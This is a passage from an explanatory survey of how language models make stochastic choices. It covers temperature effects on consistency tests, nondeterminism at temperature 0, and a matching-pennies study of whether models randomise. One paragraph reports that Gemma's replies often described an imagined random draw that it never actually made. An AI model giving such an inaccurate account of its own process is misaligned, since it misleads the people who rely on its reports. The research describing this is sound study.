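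A position effect could still explain the failures if it is stronger on longer lists. Suppose a model always picks watch a from a pair, but picks the first item on any list of eight. With the order shuffled, it picks a from every pair that includes it, but from only one in eight of the longer lists that include it. A mixture of rankings that matches the pair choices must always place a above every other watch, so it would pick a from those longer lists every time. The model would therefore fail the test badly even though its choices between two watches were perfectly consistent.

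If Chang and colleagues recorded the order of each list, they could look for this pattern by counting how often each model picked each position on menus of different sizes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also includes a condition that two labels for the same option should have the same choice probability. An experimenter could test this by listing one watch twice, at different places on a long menu. If the model picked one entry much more often than the other, the difference could come only from their positions or number labels.

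## What changes when the temperature is changed

The comparison between GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash depends partly on each model's temperature, because temperature can change how well a model's choices fit a mixture of rankings. When each answer is a single token, we can calculate how temperature affects most consistency tests without querying a model. For longer answers, we need experiments, and the few that vary the temperature have had mixed results.

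### Temperature as the size of the noise

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster prove that sampling a token is equivalent to one ranking plus noise. Each token i has its logit uᵢ as a fixed score. Sampling at temperature T gives the same probabilities as adding a random amount to every score and picking the token with the highest total:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + T εᵢ

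The noise terms εᵢ are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, also called the type I extreme-value distribution, in which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Halving the temperature halves the noise and leaves the scores alone. The proof has four steps:

1. Token i wins if εⱼ < εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/T for every other token j.
2. For a given εᵢ, each of these conditions has probability exp(−exp(−εᵢ) × exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T)). The noise terms are independent, so the probabilities multiply.
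3. Averaging the product over all values of εᵢ, with t = exp(−εᵢ), gives the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity. K is the sum of exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T) over all tokens, including i itself.
4. The integral equals 1/K, which is the softmax probability of token i.

Sampling works as if each token had an alarm that rings at a random time, at an average rate of exp(uᵢ/T), and the model output the token whose alarm rang first. If one token's logit is ln 9 higher than another's, its alarm has nine times the rate at temperature 1 and rings before the other 90% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it has 81 times the rate and rings first 98.8% of the time.

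Softmax sampling is equivalent to a random utility model within one prompt, but this doesn't guarantee that such a model fits a language model's choices across prompts with different menus of options. Logits can change with the menu, so A can score higher than B in one prompt, B higher than C in another, and C higher than A in a third. Buchanan and Foster treat consistency across menus as something to test.

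### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Their experiment asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They assumed that a portfolio's value to the model is

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where β measures risk aversion. The logit gap between two portfolios is κ times the difference in value. Sampled choices reveal only κ/T, so a researcher who doesn't know the temperature can't recover κ. But β comes from the ratio between the effects of risk and return, and the temperature cancels out.

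All twelve models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. For GPT-4o, the estimates were 0.007 for β and 0.381 for κ. Suppose GPT-4o chooses between a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10% and one with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 20%. The portfolios' values are 4.1 and 8.2, so the logit gap is about 1.55. Leaving aside any position effect, GPT-4o should pick the riskier portfolio 82% of the time at temperature 1, 96% at 0.5 and 68% at 2, although its risk aversion stays the same. These percentages are predictions, because the main experiments used only temperature 1. Buchanan and Foster suggest repeating the estimate at other temperatures to check that β stays the same.

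Each model received a score from 0 to 1 on each of six indices. Three of these depend only on which option is more probable, so temperature can't affect them.

| Index | What a score of 1 requires | Range across models | Depends on temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every answer is an option on the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 | Yes |
| Reflexivity | Two labels for the same portfolio are equally probable | 0.000 to 0.836 | Yes |
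| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk is more probable | 1.000 | No |
| Continuity | Gradually improving a portfolio takes it through a point of indifference | 1.000 | No |
| Transitivity | Majority choices contain no cycles | 0.857 to 1.000 | No |
| IIA | Adding a clearly worse portfolio leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 | Yes |

The IIA index for one comparison is 2 / (1 + exp(|D|/T)), where D is the change in the logit gap after adding the third portfolio. A comparison that scores 0.122 at temperature 1 would score 0.41 at temperature 2 with the same logits.

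This makes the scores hard to compare between models. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest IIA score and the highest κ (1.482), while Llama 3.1 8B had the highest IIA score and the lowest κ (0.039). The same difference in value therefore moves Gemma's logits 38 times as far as Llama's. Ranking the seven open models by κ reverses their IIA ranking except for one neighbouring pair. A low IIA score may therefore reflect widely spaced logits more than confusion caused by the extra option.

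A training experiment in the same paper supports part of this explanation. The researchers trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk aversion but with κ set to 1, 2 and 4. Doubling κ has the same effect on the probabilities as halving the temperature. The IIA scores were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496. If raising κ had only rescaled the first model's logits, the score would have stayed at about 0.90 or higher for a κ of 2 and 0.80 or higher for a κ of 4, so training with a larger κ must also have changed how the model responded to the third option.

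### Which verdicts depend on temperature

If a model picks x over y with odds r at temperature 1, the odds at temperature T are r raised to the power 1/T. This keeps even odds even and never changes which of two pairwise probabilities is larger. Weak and strong stochastic transitivity depend only on those two things, so a model that passes either at one temperature passes it at every other. Temperature also doesn't affect whether a model satisfies the ratio form of IIA, because equal ratios remain equal when raised to the same power. It changes only the size of a violation, which is why the IIA index changes.

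The triangle inequality adds probabilities, so the result of the test depends on their size. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x with probability 0.6 each. The left-hand side of the inequality is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is below the limit of 1, and the choices fit a mixture of rankings. At temperature 0.5, the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25 and each probability rises to 0.69. The left-hand side is now 1.08, and no mixture fits. The choices stop fitting a mixture when the temperature falls below about 0.58.

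The next table gives the left-hand side of the inequality, which must not exceed 1, for this cycle and for the earlier probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. The majorities for those earlier probabilities follow the ranking xyz at every temperature.

| Temperature | Cycle of three 0.6 preferences | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.01 |
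| 0.1 | 1.95 | 1.0002 |

Both sets of choices pass at temperature 2 and fail at 0.5. As the temperature falls further, the cycle's violation approaches its maximum, while the other violation becomes too small to detect by sampling. At temperature 0.1, an experimenter would see a clear contradiction in the cycle and an almost perfect ranking in the other set.

Lowering the temperature can turn a pass on the triangle inequality into a failure, but never the reverse. If the majority preferences form a cycle, all three majority probabilities rise. If they don't, every minority share shrinks, but the share for x against z shrinks most slowly because that pair has the smallest logit gap, so once it exceeds the other two combined, it remains larger as the temperature falls. Raising the temperature far enough brings every probability close to one half, so any model passes.

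Regularity can change too. Suppose a model picks x with probability 0.5 from a pair and 0.45 from a triple, where the other two options have 0.275 each. Adding the third option has lowered x's probability, as regularity requires. At temperature 0.5, x still has 0.5 in the pair, but in the triple it has

0.45² / (0.45² + 0.275² + 0.275²) ≈ 0.57

which violates regularity. The option x is only tied in the pair but is the clear favourite in the triple, and cooling favours favourites. In this example the violation appears at any temperature below about 0.71.

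Lowering the temperature can't fix a regularity violation between a pair and a triple either. Let C be the odds of y against x in the pair, and let A and B be the odds of the other two options against x in the triple. Regularity fails if A + B is less than C. Lowering the temperature raises A, B and C to the same power above 1, and the new A + B is still less than the new C.

Wasson and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and these rules show which of their results apply at other temperatures. The 36 sets of moral choices that passed the majority test would pass at any temperature. But at a high enough temperature, all 60 sets, rather than 13, would fit a mixture of rankings, and none would pass the 90% test. At a low enough temperature, all 36 would pass the 90% test, except any with an exact tie. The published probabilities are enough to calculate the results at every temperature, and so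 to find where these changes happen, without querying the models again.

### Longer answers, truncated sampling and pooled prompts

When answers are several tokens long, temperature can change even which option the model picks most often. Suppose an answer has four possible openings. Three have a probability of 20% each and always lead to x, while the fourth has a probability of 40% and always leads to y. At temperature 1, the model picks x 60% of the time. At 0.5, the openings are weighted by their squared probabilities, which are 0.04 for each opening that leads to x and 0.16 for the one that leads to y, so the model picks y 57% of the time. At temperature 0, it always picks y. If this happened on one of the three pairs formed by three options, a ranking could become a cycle.

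Even a one-letter answer can correspond to several tokens. Buchanan and Foster found seven tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary that all read as "A" if you ignore spaces and capitalisation. They added up the probabilities of these tokens, but the combined logit of such a group depends on the temperature.

Truncated sampling removes improbable tokens before the draw. A common form, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. With a threshold of 0.9 and two options, an option with a probability of 0.91 becomes certain, while one with 0.85 stays at 0.85 because the other option is also kept. If a model chooses A over B with probability 0.91, B over C with 0.91, and A over C with 0.85, a mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities. It can't produce the truncated probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.85, because a ranking that puts A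 above B and B above C must also put A above C.

Truncation can also hide a violation at one temperature but not at another. The probabilities 0.95, 0.95 and 0.92 violate strong stochastic transitivity, but a top-p threshold of 0.9 raises all three to 1, so the model passes. At temperature 2, the original probabilities fall to about 0.81, 0.81 and 0.77. If the system applies the threshold after the temperature, as is usual, the threshold removes nothing and the model fails. Buchanan and Foster avoided the problem by setting top-p to 1, which keeps every token.

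Pooling different prompts causes similar trouble, because lowering the temperature for each prompt and then averaging gives a different result from averaging first and then lowering the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model picks x over y with probabilities of 99%, 40% and 40% under three wordings. The average is 60%, but at temperature 0.2 it falls to 41%, so the pooled preference switches from x to y.

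Pooling two orders of the same pair can't reverse a majority in this way, but it can affect strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model picks one option 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other, for an average of 55%, while in another pair it picks an option 54% of the time in both orders. At temperature 0.2 the first average falls to 50% and the second rises to 69%, so the second pair now shows the stronger preference. Chang and colleagues' watch data pool many orders, so the overall shares are not enough to predict the results at another temperature.

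### Ten temperatures and 300 airports

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked open models to give a whole distribution of preferences in one answer. In the main task, the model took the role of a traveller, read a list of 300 American airports and gave a probability for each destination it might visit in the next year. The researchers repeated each question up to twenty times in separate queries.

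One study compared ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 in six settings, using 600 queries. It measured stability by taking the five most probable destinations from each of two answers and dividing the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one. The average overlap was 0.93 at temperature 0.2 and 0.81 at 1.0. Two lists that differ by one destination share four out of six, an overlap of 0.67. If no two lists differed by more than that, about one pair of lists in five differed at temperature 0.2 and more than half differed at 1.0.

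In all six settings, temperature also had a statistically significant effect on the highest probability in the list, the spread of the distribution and the share going to the top five destinations. But other differences between the questions and models mattered as much or more. In the main runs at temperature 0.2, consecutive answers had an average overlap of only 0.72. Between Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.12.

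Temperature indirectly affects the probabilities that a model writes out. At temperature 0, a model could still report a divided preference, writing "60% Chicago, 40% Denver" every time. When Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.2 to 0, the number of destinations named across repeated answers for trips from Indianapolis fell only from 32 to 27. They conclude that most of the variety in the less likely destinations does not come from sampling. They also varied the number of options to check that their findings held, but their measures compare whole distributions and don't test regularity or the other consistency conditions.

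### GPT-4o and Claude on insurance claims

In *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed*, Helzner (2026) varied the temperature in a task with real menus. GPT-4o wrote a short assessment of each of several insurance claims, then read the assessments and chose one claim to send for investigation. Helzner built 100 menus from 30 claims and presented each menu in three orders at each of five temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5), which gave 1,500 choices. On one menu at temperature 0, GPT-4o chose the same claim in all three orders, a $60,000 theft with no sign of forced entry.

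In the statistical model fitted to the choices, the probability of choosing a claim is proportional to exp(α × expected utility). When α is zero, the choices are random, and as α increases, they follow the fitted utilities more reliably. The estimated α was highest at temperature 0 and lowest at 1.5. A straight line through the five estimates had a slope of about −31 per unit of temperature, with a 99% probability that the slope was negative.

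The decline does not follow the softmax formula, though. If temperature affected only a one-token choice between fixed utilities, α would be proportional to 1/T and fall by 57% between 0.3 and 0.7, but the estimates at those two temperatures were almost the same. One reason may be that α also reflects how well the fitted utilities describe the choices, so it can be modest even for a model that never changes its answer. Temperature also affects the written assessments, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect on the final choice.

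Helzner repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found no clear decline. The estimates of α were about 74, 55, 77, 74 and 57 at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (2026), a report from the same project, adds a second task in which both models chose between gambles on draws from urns, some of which had uncertain contents.

| Model and task | Slope of α | 90% interval | Probability of a decline |
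|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −30.8 | −65.5 to −8.3 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, gambles | −48.0 | −90.2 to −12.5 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −3.6 | −53.6 to 38.5 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gambles | −18.8 | −65.3 to 24.5 | 77% |

Helzner concludes that the effect of temperature on one company's model may not carry over to another's. The data are weaker evidence of a difference than the table might suggest. Both of Claude's intervals include the slope estimated for GPT-4o on the same task, so Claude could have the same decline. The probability that GPT-4o's slope is steeper than Claude's is 82% for insurance and 80% for gambles.

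The temperature ranges also differed. Anthropic allowed temperatures only up to 1, so Claude could not be tested at 1.5, where GPT-4o was least consistent. Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B differ by a factor of 38 in how far a difference in value moves their logits, so one chooses far more consistently than the other at the same temperature. The project also chose the last two combinations of model and task after an earlier result had failed to recur, so *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* describes the analysis as exploratory.

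### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

At temperature 0, the system takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. In practice, the logits can vary slightly between runs.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. In ordinary double precision, 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + 1 − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds 10²⁰ + 1 to 10²⁰. Computing a logit involves a great many additions. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of these additions. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. If the top two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the system picks, and all the text that follows may then be different.

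In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified the main reason answers vary at temperature 0: batch size affects the order in which the model's calculations add numbers. Its researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 texts were the same.

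A one-token answer is much less exposed to this problem than a long one because a near tie can matter at only one point. Even so, some models occasionally changed their answers when Jee and Shaw repeated questions about films at temperature 0. A test with one sample per question at temperature 0 could find a cycle one day and none the next if the menus involved were nearly tied.

The usual statistics also don't apply to this kind of variation. Twenty answers at temperature 0 are not independent draws from the softmax distribution, because requests sent together may share the same server conditions. The fraction choosing x could be 100% in the morning and 0% in the evening, even though the token probabilities would show that the model gives x a probability of almost exactly one half both times.

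Companies don't always let researchers choose the temperature. At the time of Helzner's experiments, OpenAI accepted values from 0 to 2 and Anthropic from 0 to 1. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2, users can set the temperature or get token probabilities only with reasoning switched off. When a model reasons before it answers, outside researchers may therefore be able to measure choice probabilities only at a temperature the company has chosen.

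## Matching pennies: when varied answers are the right ones

The tests so far check whether one ranking, or a mixture of rankings, can explain a model's varied answers. But in some games an opponent can easily beat a player who always gives the same answer, so a rational player should vary its choices. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play such a game. Most of their answers varied too little, and some that came close to the right proportions did so for other reasons.

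### The game and its equilibrium

In matching pennies, two players choose at the same time. Row earns more when the choices match, and Column earns more when they don't. Foster used an asymmetric version from a 2001 study by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which one of Row's prizes can be much larger than the others. With a base prize of $100 and a multiplier of 8, the players earn these amounts, with Row's given first:

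| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If Row always plays Top, Column should play Right. Row should then switch to Bottom, Column to Left, and Row back to Top. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, both players must choose at random to reach one.

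Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column expects 100p + 200(1 − p) from Left and 200p + 100(1 − p) from Right, which are equal when p = 1/2. Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects 800q + 100(1 − q) from Top and 100q + 200(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/8.

Row's large prize therefore affects how Column should play, but not how Row should play. If the prize were $400, Column should play Left a quarter of the time, and Row should still play Top half the time. A Row player who simply goes after the large prize will play Top more often as the prize grows.

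In equilibrium, Row expects $187.50 from either action, so for a single choice, tossing a coin earns Row no more on average than playing Top. Mixing protects Row against an opponent who can predict its choice. If Column knows that Row will play Top, Column earns $200 instead of the equilibrium $150, and Row earns $100.

### Six models, with reasoning on and off

Foster ran three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) with reasoning on and off, and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) with reasoning on. The main results use temperature 1, except for Haiku, which ran at its default. The open models sampled without truncating the token distribution.

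Each model played both roles, with multipliers of 2, 4 and 8 and base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. Each game had twelve versions, which differed in the letters that stood for the actions and the order of the list. The open models gave 40 valid answers to each version (8,640 in each condition), and the commercial models gave 10 (2,160 in each condition). Every answer came from a new conversation. The prompt described a one-time decision and didn't tell the models to randomise or to maximise their earnings.

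In another condition, the models could request a random number between 0 and 1 and use it in any way. The table gives the percentage of answers for a multiplier of 8, with the three base prizes combined.

| Model | Top, reasoning off | Top, reasoning on | Top, with random numbers | Left, reasoning off | Left, reasoning on | Left, with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
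| Gemma 4 31B | 97.2 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.3 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 52.4 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 55.4 | 96.9 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 46.9 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 95.0 | 55.0 | not tested | 16.7 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | not tested | 97.5 | 58.3 | not tested | 23.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not tested | 98.9 | 78.1 | not tested | 0.0 | 0.3 |

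With reasoning on, all six models went after the large prize as Row, as did 96% of the people in Goeree and Holt's study. The models' shares differed significantly from equilibrium in both roles at multipliers of 4 and 8.

As Column, Gemma and Haiku came close to the equilibrium but hardly responded when it changed. Lowering the multiplier to 4 doubles the equilibrium share of Left to 25%, but Gemma's share rose only to 16.2% and Haiku's to 19.4%. Nemotron chose the first action on the list in 95.5% of its answers as Column, so its 46.9% share of Left seems to reflect list order rather than mixing.

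Foster read 68 of the replies with reasoning. In all 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the model tried to work out the equilibrium probabilities, nearly always correctly, and then argued for a single action. One of Gemma's replies included the reason "since I have to pick one". Choosing this way isn't a mistake in a one-time game against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, because both actions have the same expected earnings. But it lowers the model's expected earnings when the opponent has seen how other copies of the model answer.

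To estimate that loss, Foster used half of the answers to find an opponent's best fixed response and tested it on the other half. Without random numbers, the opponent earned 16 to 56% more than in equilibrium, depending on the model. With them, the opponent's gain was 4 to 14% against four of the models and indistinguishable from zero against Haiku and Luna.

### Following stated probabilities

A model can fail at matching pennies by choosing the wrong probabilities or by failing to follow the right ones. Foster tested separately whether the models could follow given probabilities, with no opponent or prizes, by telling them to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise.

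When the two probabilities were unequal and reasoning was on, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, instead of the roughly 166 expected from following the instructions, and Nemotron did so in 46 of 3,840, instead of about 666. With random numbers, all six models came about as close to the stated probabilities as truly random choices would have over the same number of answers.

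The models sometimes wrote as if they had randomised when they hadn't. A keyword search for phrases describing an imagined random outcome matched 64.5% of Gemma's replies, but none of its replies chose the less likely letter.

Foster concludes that the models struggle both to choose a suitable mix and to carry it out, and that random numbers largely solve the second problem but not the first. Gemma, for example, requested a random number in 98% of its game decisions when the multiplier was 2, but in only 7% when it was 4 or 8.

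### Four reasons why answers vary

With reasoning off, answers to the same prompt vary because of token-level noise from sampling the answer token. Raising the temperature increases this noise whether or not the game requires more variety. Between temperatures of 0.25 and 1.25, the average share of Qwen's less common answer rose from 9% to 31%. From a temperature of 0.25 to 1.5, Gemma's share of Left at a multiplier of 8 rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the equilibrium of 12.5%.

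Answers may also vary because the model is indifferent. In that case, adding a dollar to one option's prizes should make the model choose that option consistently, whereas with token-level noise it should only slightly change how often the model picks each option. Davidson and Marschak (1959, quoted in Dohmen and Gerasimou) warned that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive".

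However, indifference doesn't always produce variety. At a multiplier of 2, the two actions are equivalent for Row. With a $100 base prize, Qwen called its choice arbitrary in 98.5% of its replies as Row. Yet across all three prizes, it chose the first listed action in 1,432 of 1,440 replies. Pooling the two list orders gives an even split that only looks like mixing, as with the earlier model that always picks the first option.

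If a model randomises deliberately, the share of times it chooses each option should match the intended probabilities, and it should use a random number when one is available. Haiku requested a random number in 2,139 of 2,160 game decisions, and its shares moved close to equilibrium in both roles. Without random numbers, a model could still randomise by sampling its final token with the intended probabilities, but none of the six models did this reliably.

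Finally, answers seem to vary at least partly because the model's reasoning leads to different predictions about the opponent. As Row with a multiplier of 4, Gemini chose Top in 64% of its answers, and two answers to the same prompt agreed only 57% of the time. Foster read ten replies Gemini gave as Row, from games with multipliers of 4 and 8. In eight, Gemini predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. In the other two, it predicted that Column would expect Row to go after the large prize, so it chose Bottom.

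An experimenter could test whether the variation comes from the reasoning or from token-level noise by fixing one chain of reasoning and resampling only the final answer, perhaps a hundred times. If the answers still vary, the cause is noise at the last step. If they vary only when the model writes a new chain, the cause is the differences between chains. Foster counted final answers and didn't make this comparison, but anyone could with the three open models.

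### Two chains of reasoning

When a model reasons first, its choice probability is an average over all the chains it could write:

P(Left) = Σ P(chain) × P(Left given that chain)

Suppose a model playing Column writes one of two chains of reasoning. Haiku used both arguments in Foster's game, but the numbers here are invented.

| Argument in the chain | Share of chains | Probability of Left at the final token |
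|---|---|---|
| Right has the larger equilibrium probability | 80% | 0.1% |
| Column expects the same from both, and only Left can give the two players $900 in total | 20% | 99.9% |

The model plays Left with probability 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.999, or about 20%. Two answers from separate conversations differ 32% of the time, while two answers sampled after the same chain differ only 0.2% of the time. An experimenter who generates one chain and reads the probability of Left at the final token will see either 0.1% or 99.9%, and will wrongly conclude that the model almost never changes its answer.

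When each reasoning chain nearly settles the model's answer, averaging the final-token probabilities over many chains gives the right result but is hardly more precise than counting answers. With 100 chains, both methods have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If every chain instead left the model with a 20% probability of Left, the final-token probability from a single chain would give the exact figure. Counting answers can't distinguish these two kinds of model, because both play Left about 20% of the time.

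Reading one chain per menu can also create false contradictions. Suppose a model is evenly split on all three pairs of options, while each chain makes it nearly certain of one answer. Its true choice probabilities fit a mixture of rankings, but an experimenter who reads one chain per pair will see a cycle of nearly certain choices a quarter of the time.

Chains could produce a mixture of rankings if each chain followed one of several fixed rankings and the menu didn't affect how often each ranking came up. But the menu is part of the prompt, so changing it may change which arguments the model is likely to write.

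### When people know that a question will be repeated

Researchers can't hold a person's train of thought fixed and ask for the answer again. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, instead told people that a question was about to be repeated. They reasoned that people whose answers vary because of changing moods or mistakes should then give the same answer each time, while people who want to randomise may still vary theirs.

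Their 80 participants chose between pairs of lotteries. When the three repetitions of a question were far apart and unannounced, 90% changed their answer at least once. When the repetitions were announced and came in a row, 71% still did. Participants could also pay about five cents to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. Nearly all the variation occurred in questions where neither lottery was clearly better. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the design and found that similar shares of participants changed their answers, 84% and 65%.

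Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, argue that most inconsistent choices occur because people are nearly indifferent between the options. In the original study's hard questions, the lotteries' expected values differed by at most 7.25 tokens, and in the easy ones by at least 15. In their own experiment, 103 people answered 37 questions four times each and later chose directly how often they wanted each lottery. The mixes they chose did not match the shares in their repeated answers. In another of their experiments, participants took a paid coin toss only 4.5% of the time.

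By contrast, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) report in *Ranges of Randomization* that most people chose to randomise over "very large" ranges of values, which is hard to explain by indifference alone. The human evidence therefore suggests that people sometimes randomise deliberately, but it doesn't show that most varied answers arise this way.

A model that gives each answer in a new conversation can't balance one answer against another as a person can. When Foster showed models their earlier choices, most of them split their choices more evenly than chance would. Told to choose each letter half the time, Gemma chose each exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. A fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of the 48.

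### How deliberate mixing can violate regularity

Suppose Row has a third action, Safe, that pays each player $150 whatever Column does. If Row can choose only between Top and Safe, Column has a reason to play Right whenever Row might play Top, and Top then earns Row only $100. Row should therefore always choose Safe. If Bottom is also available, Row can play Top and Bottom with equal probability and expect $187.50. Adding Bottom thus raises the probability of Top from zero to one half, which could not happen if Row's choices came from a mixture of rankings.

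The same thing can happen without an opponent. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues model a person who randomises because a mix of options is better than any single one. They show that this necessarily leads to violations of regularity, so a rational person can fail a random utility test.

Deliberate mixing probably doesn't explain the failures in the watch study, though. A watch buyer has no opponent to outguess, and GPT-6 Luna, one of the two models that failed there, hardly ever mixed in Foster's task even when the prompt told it to.
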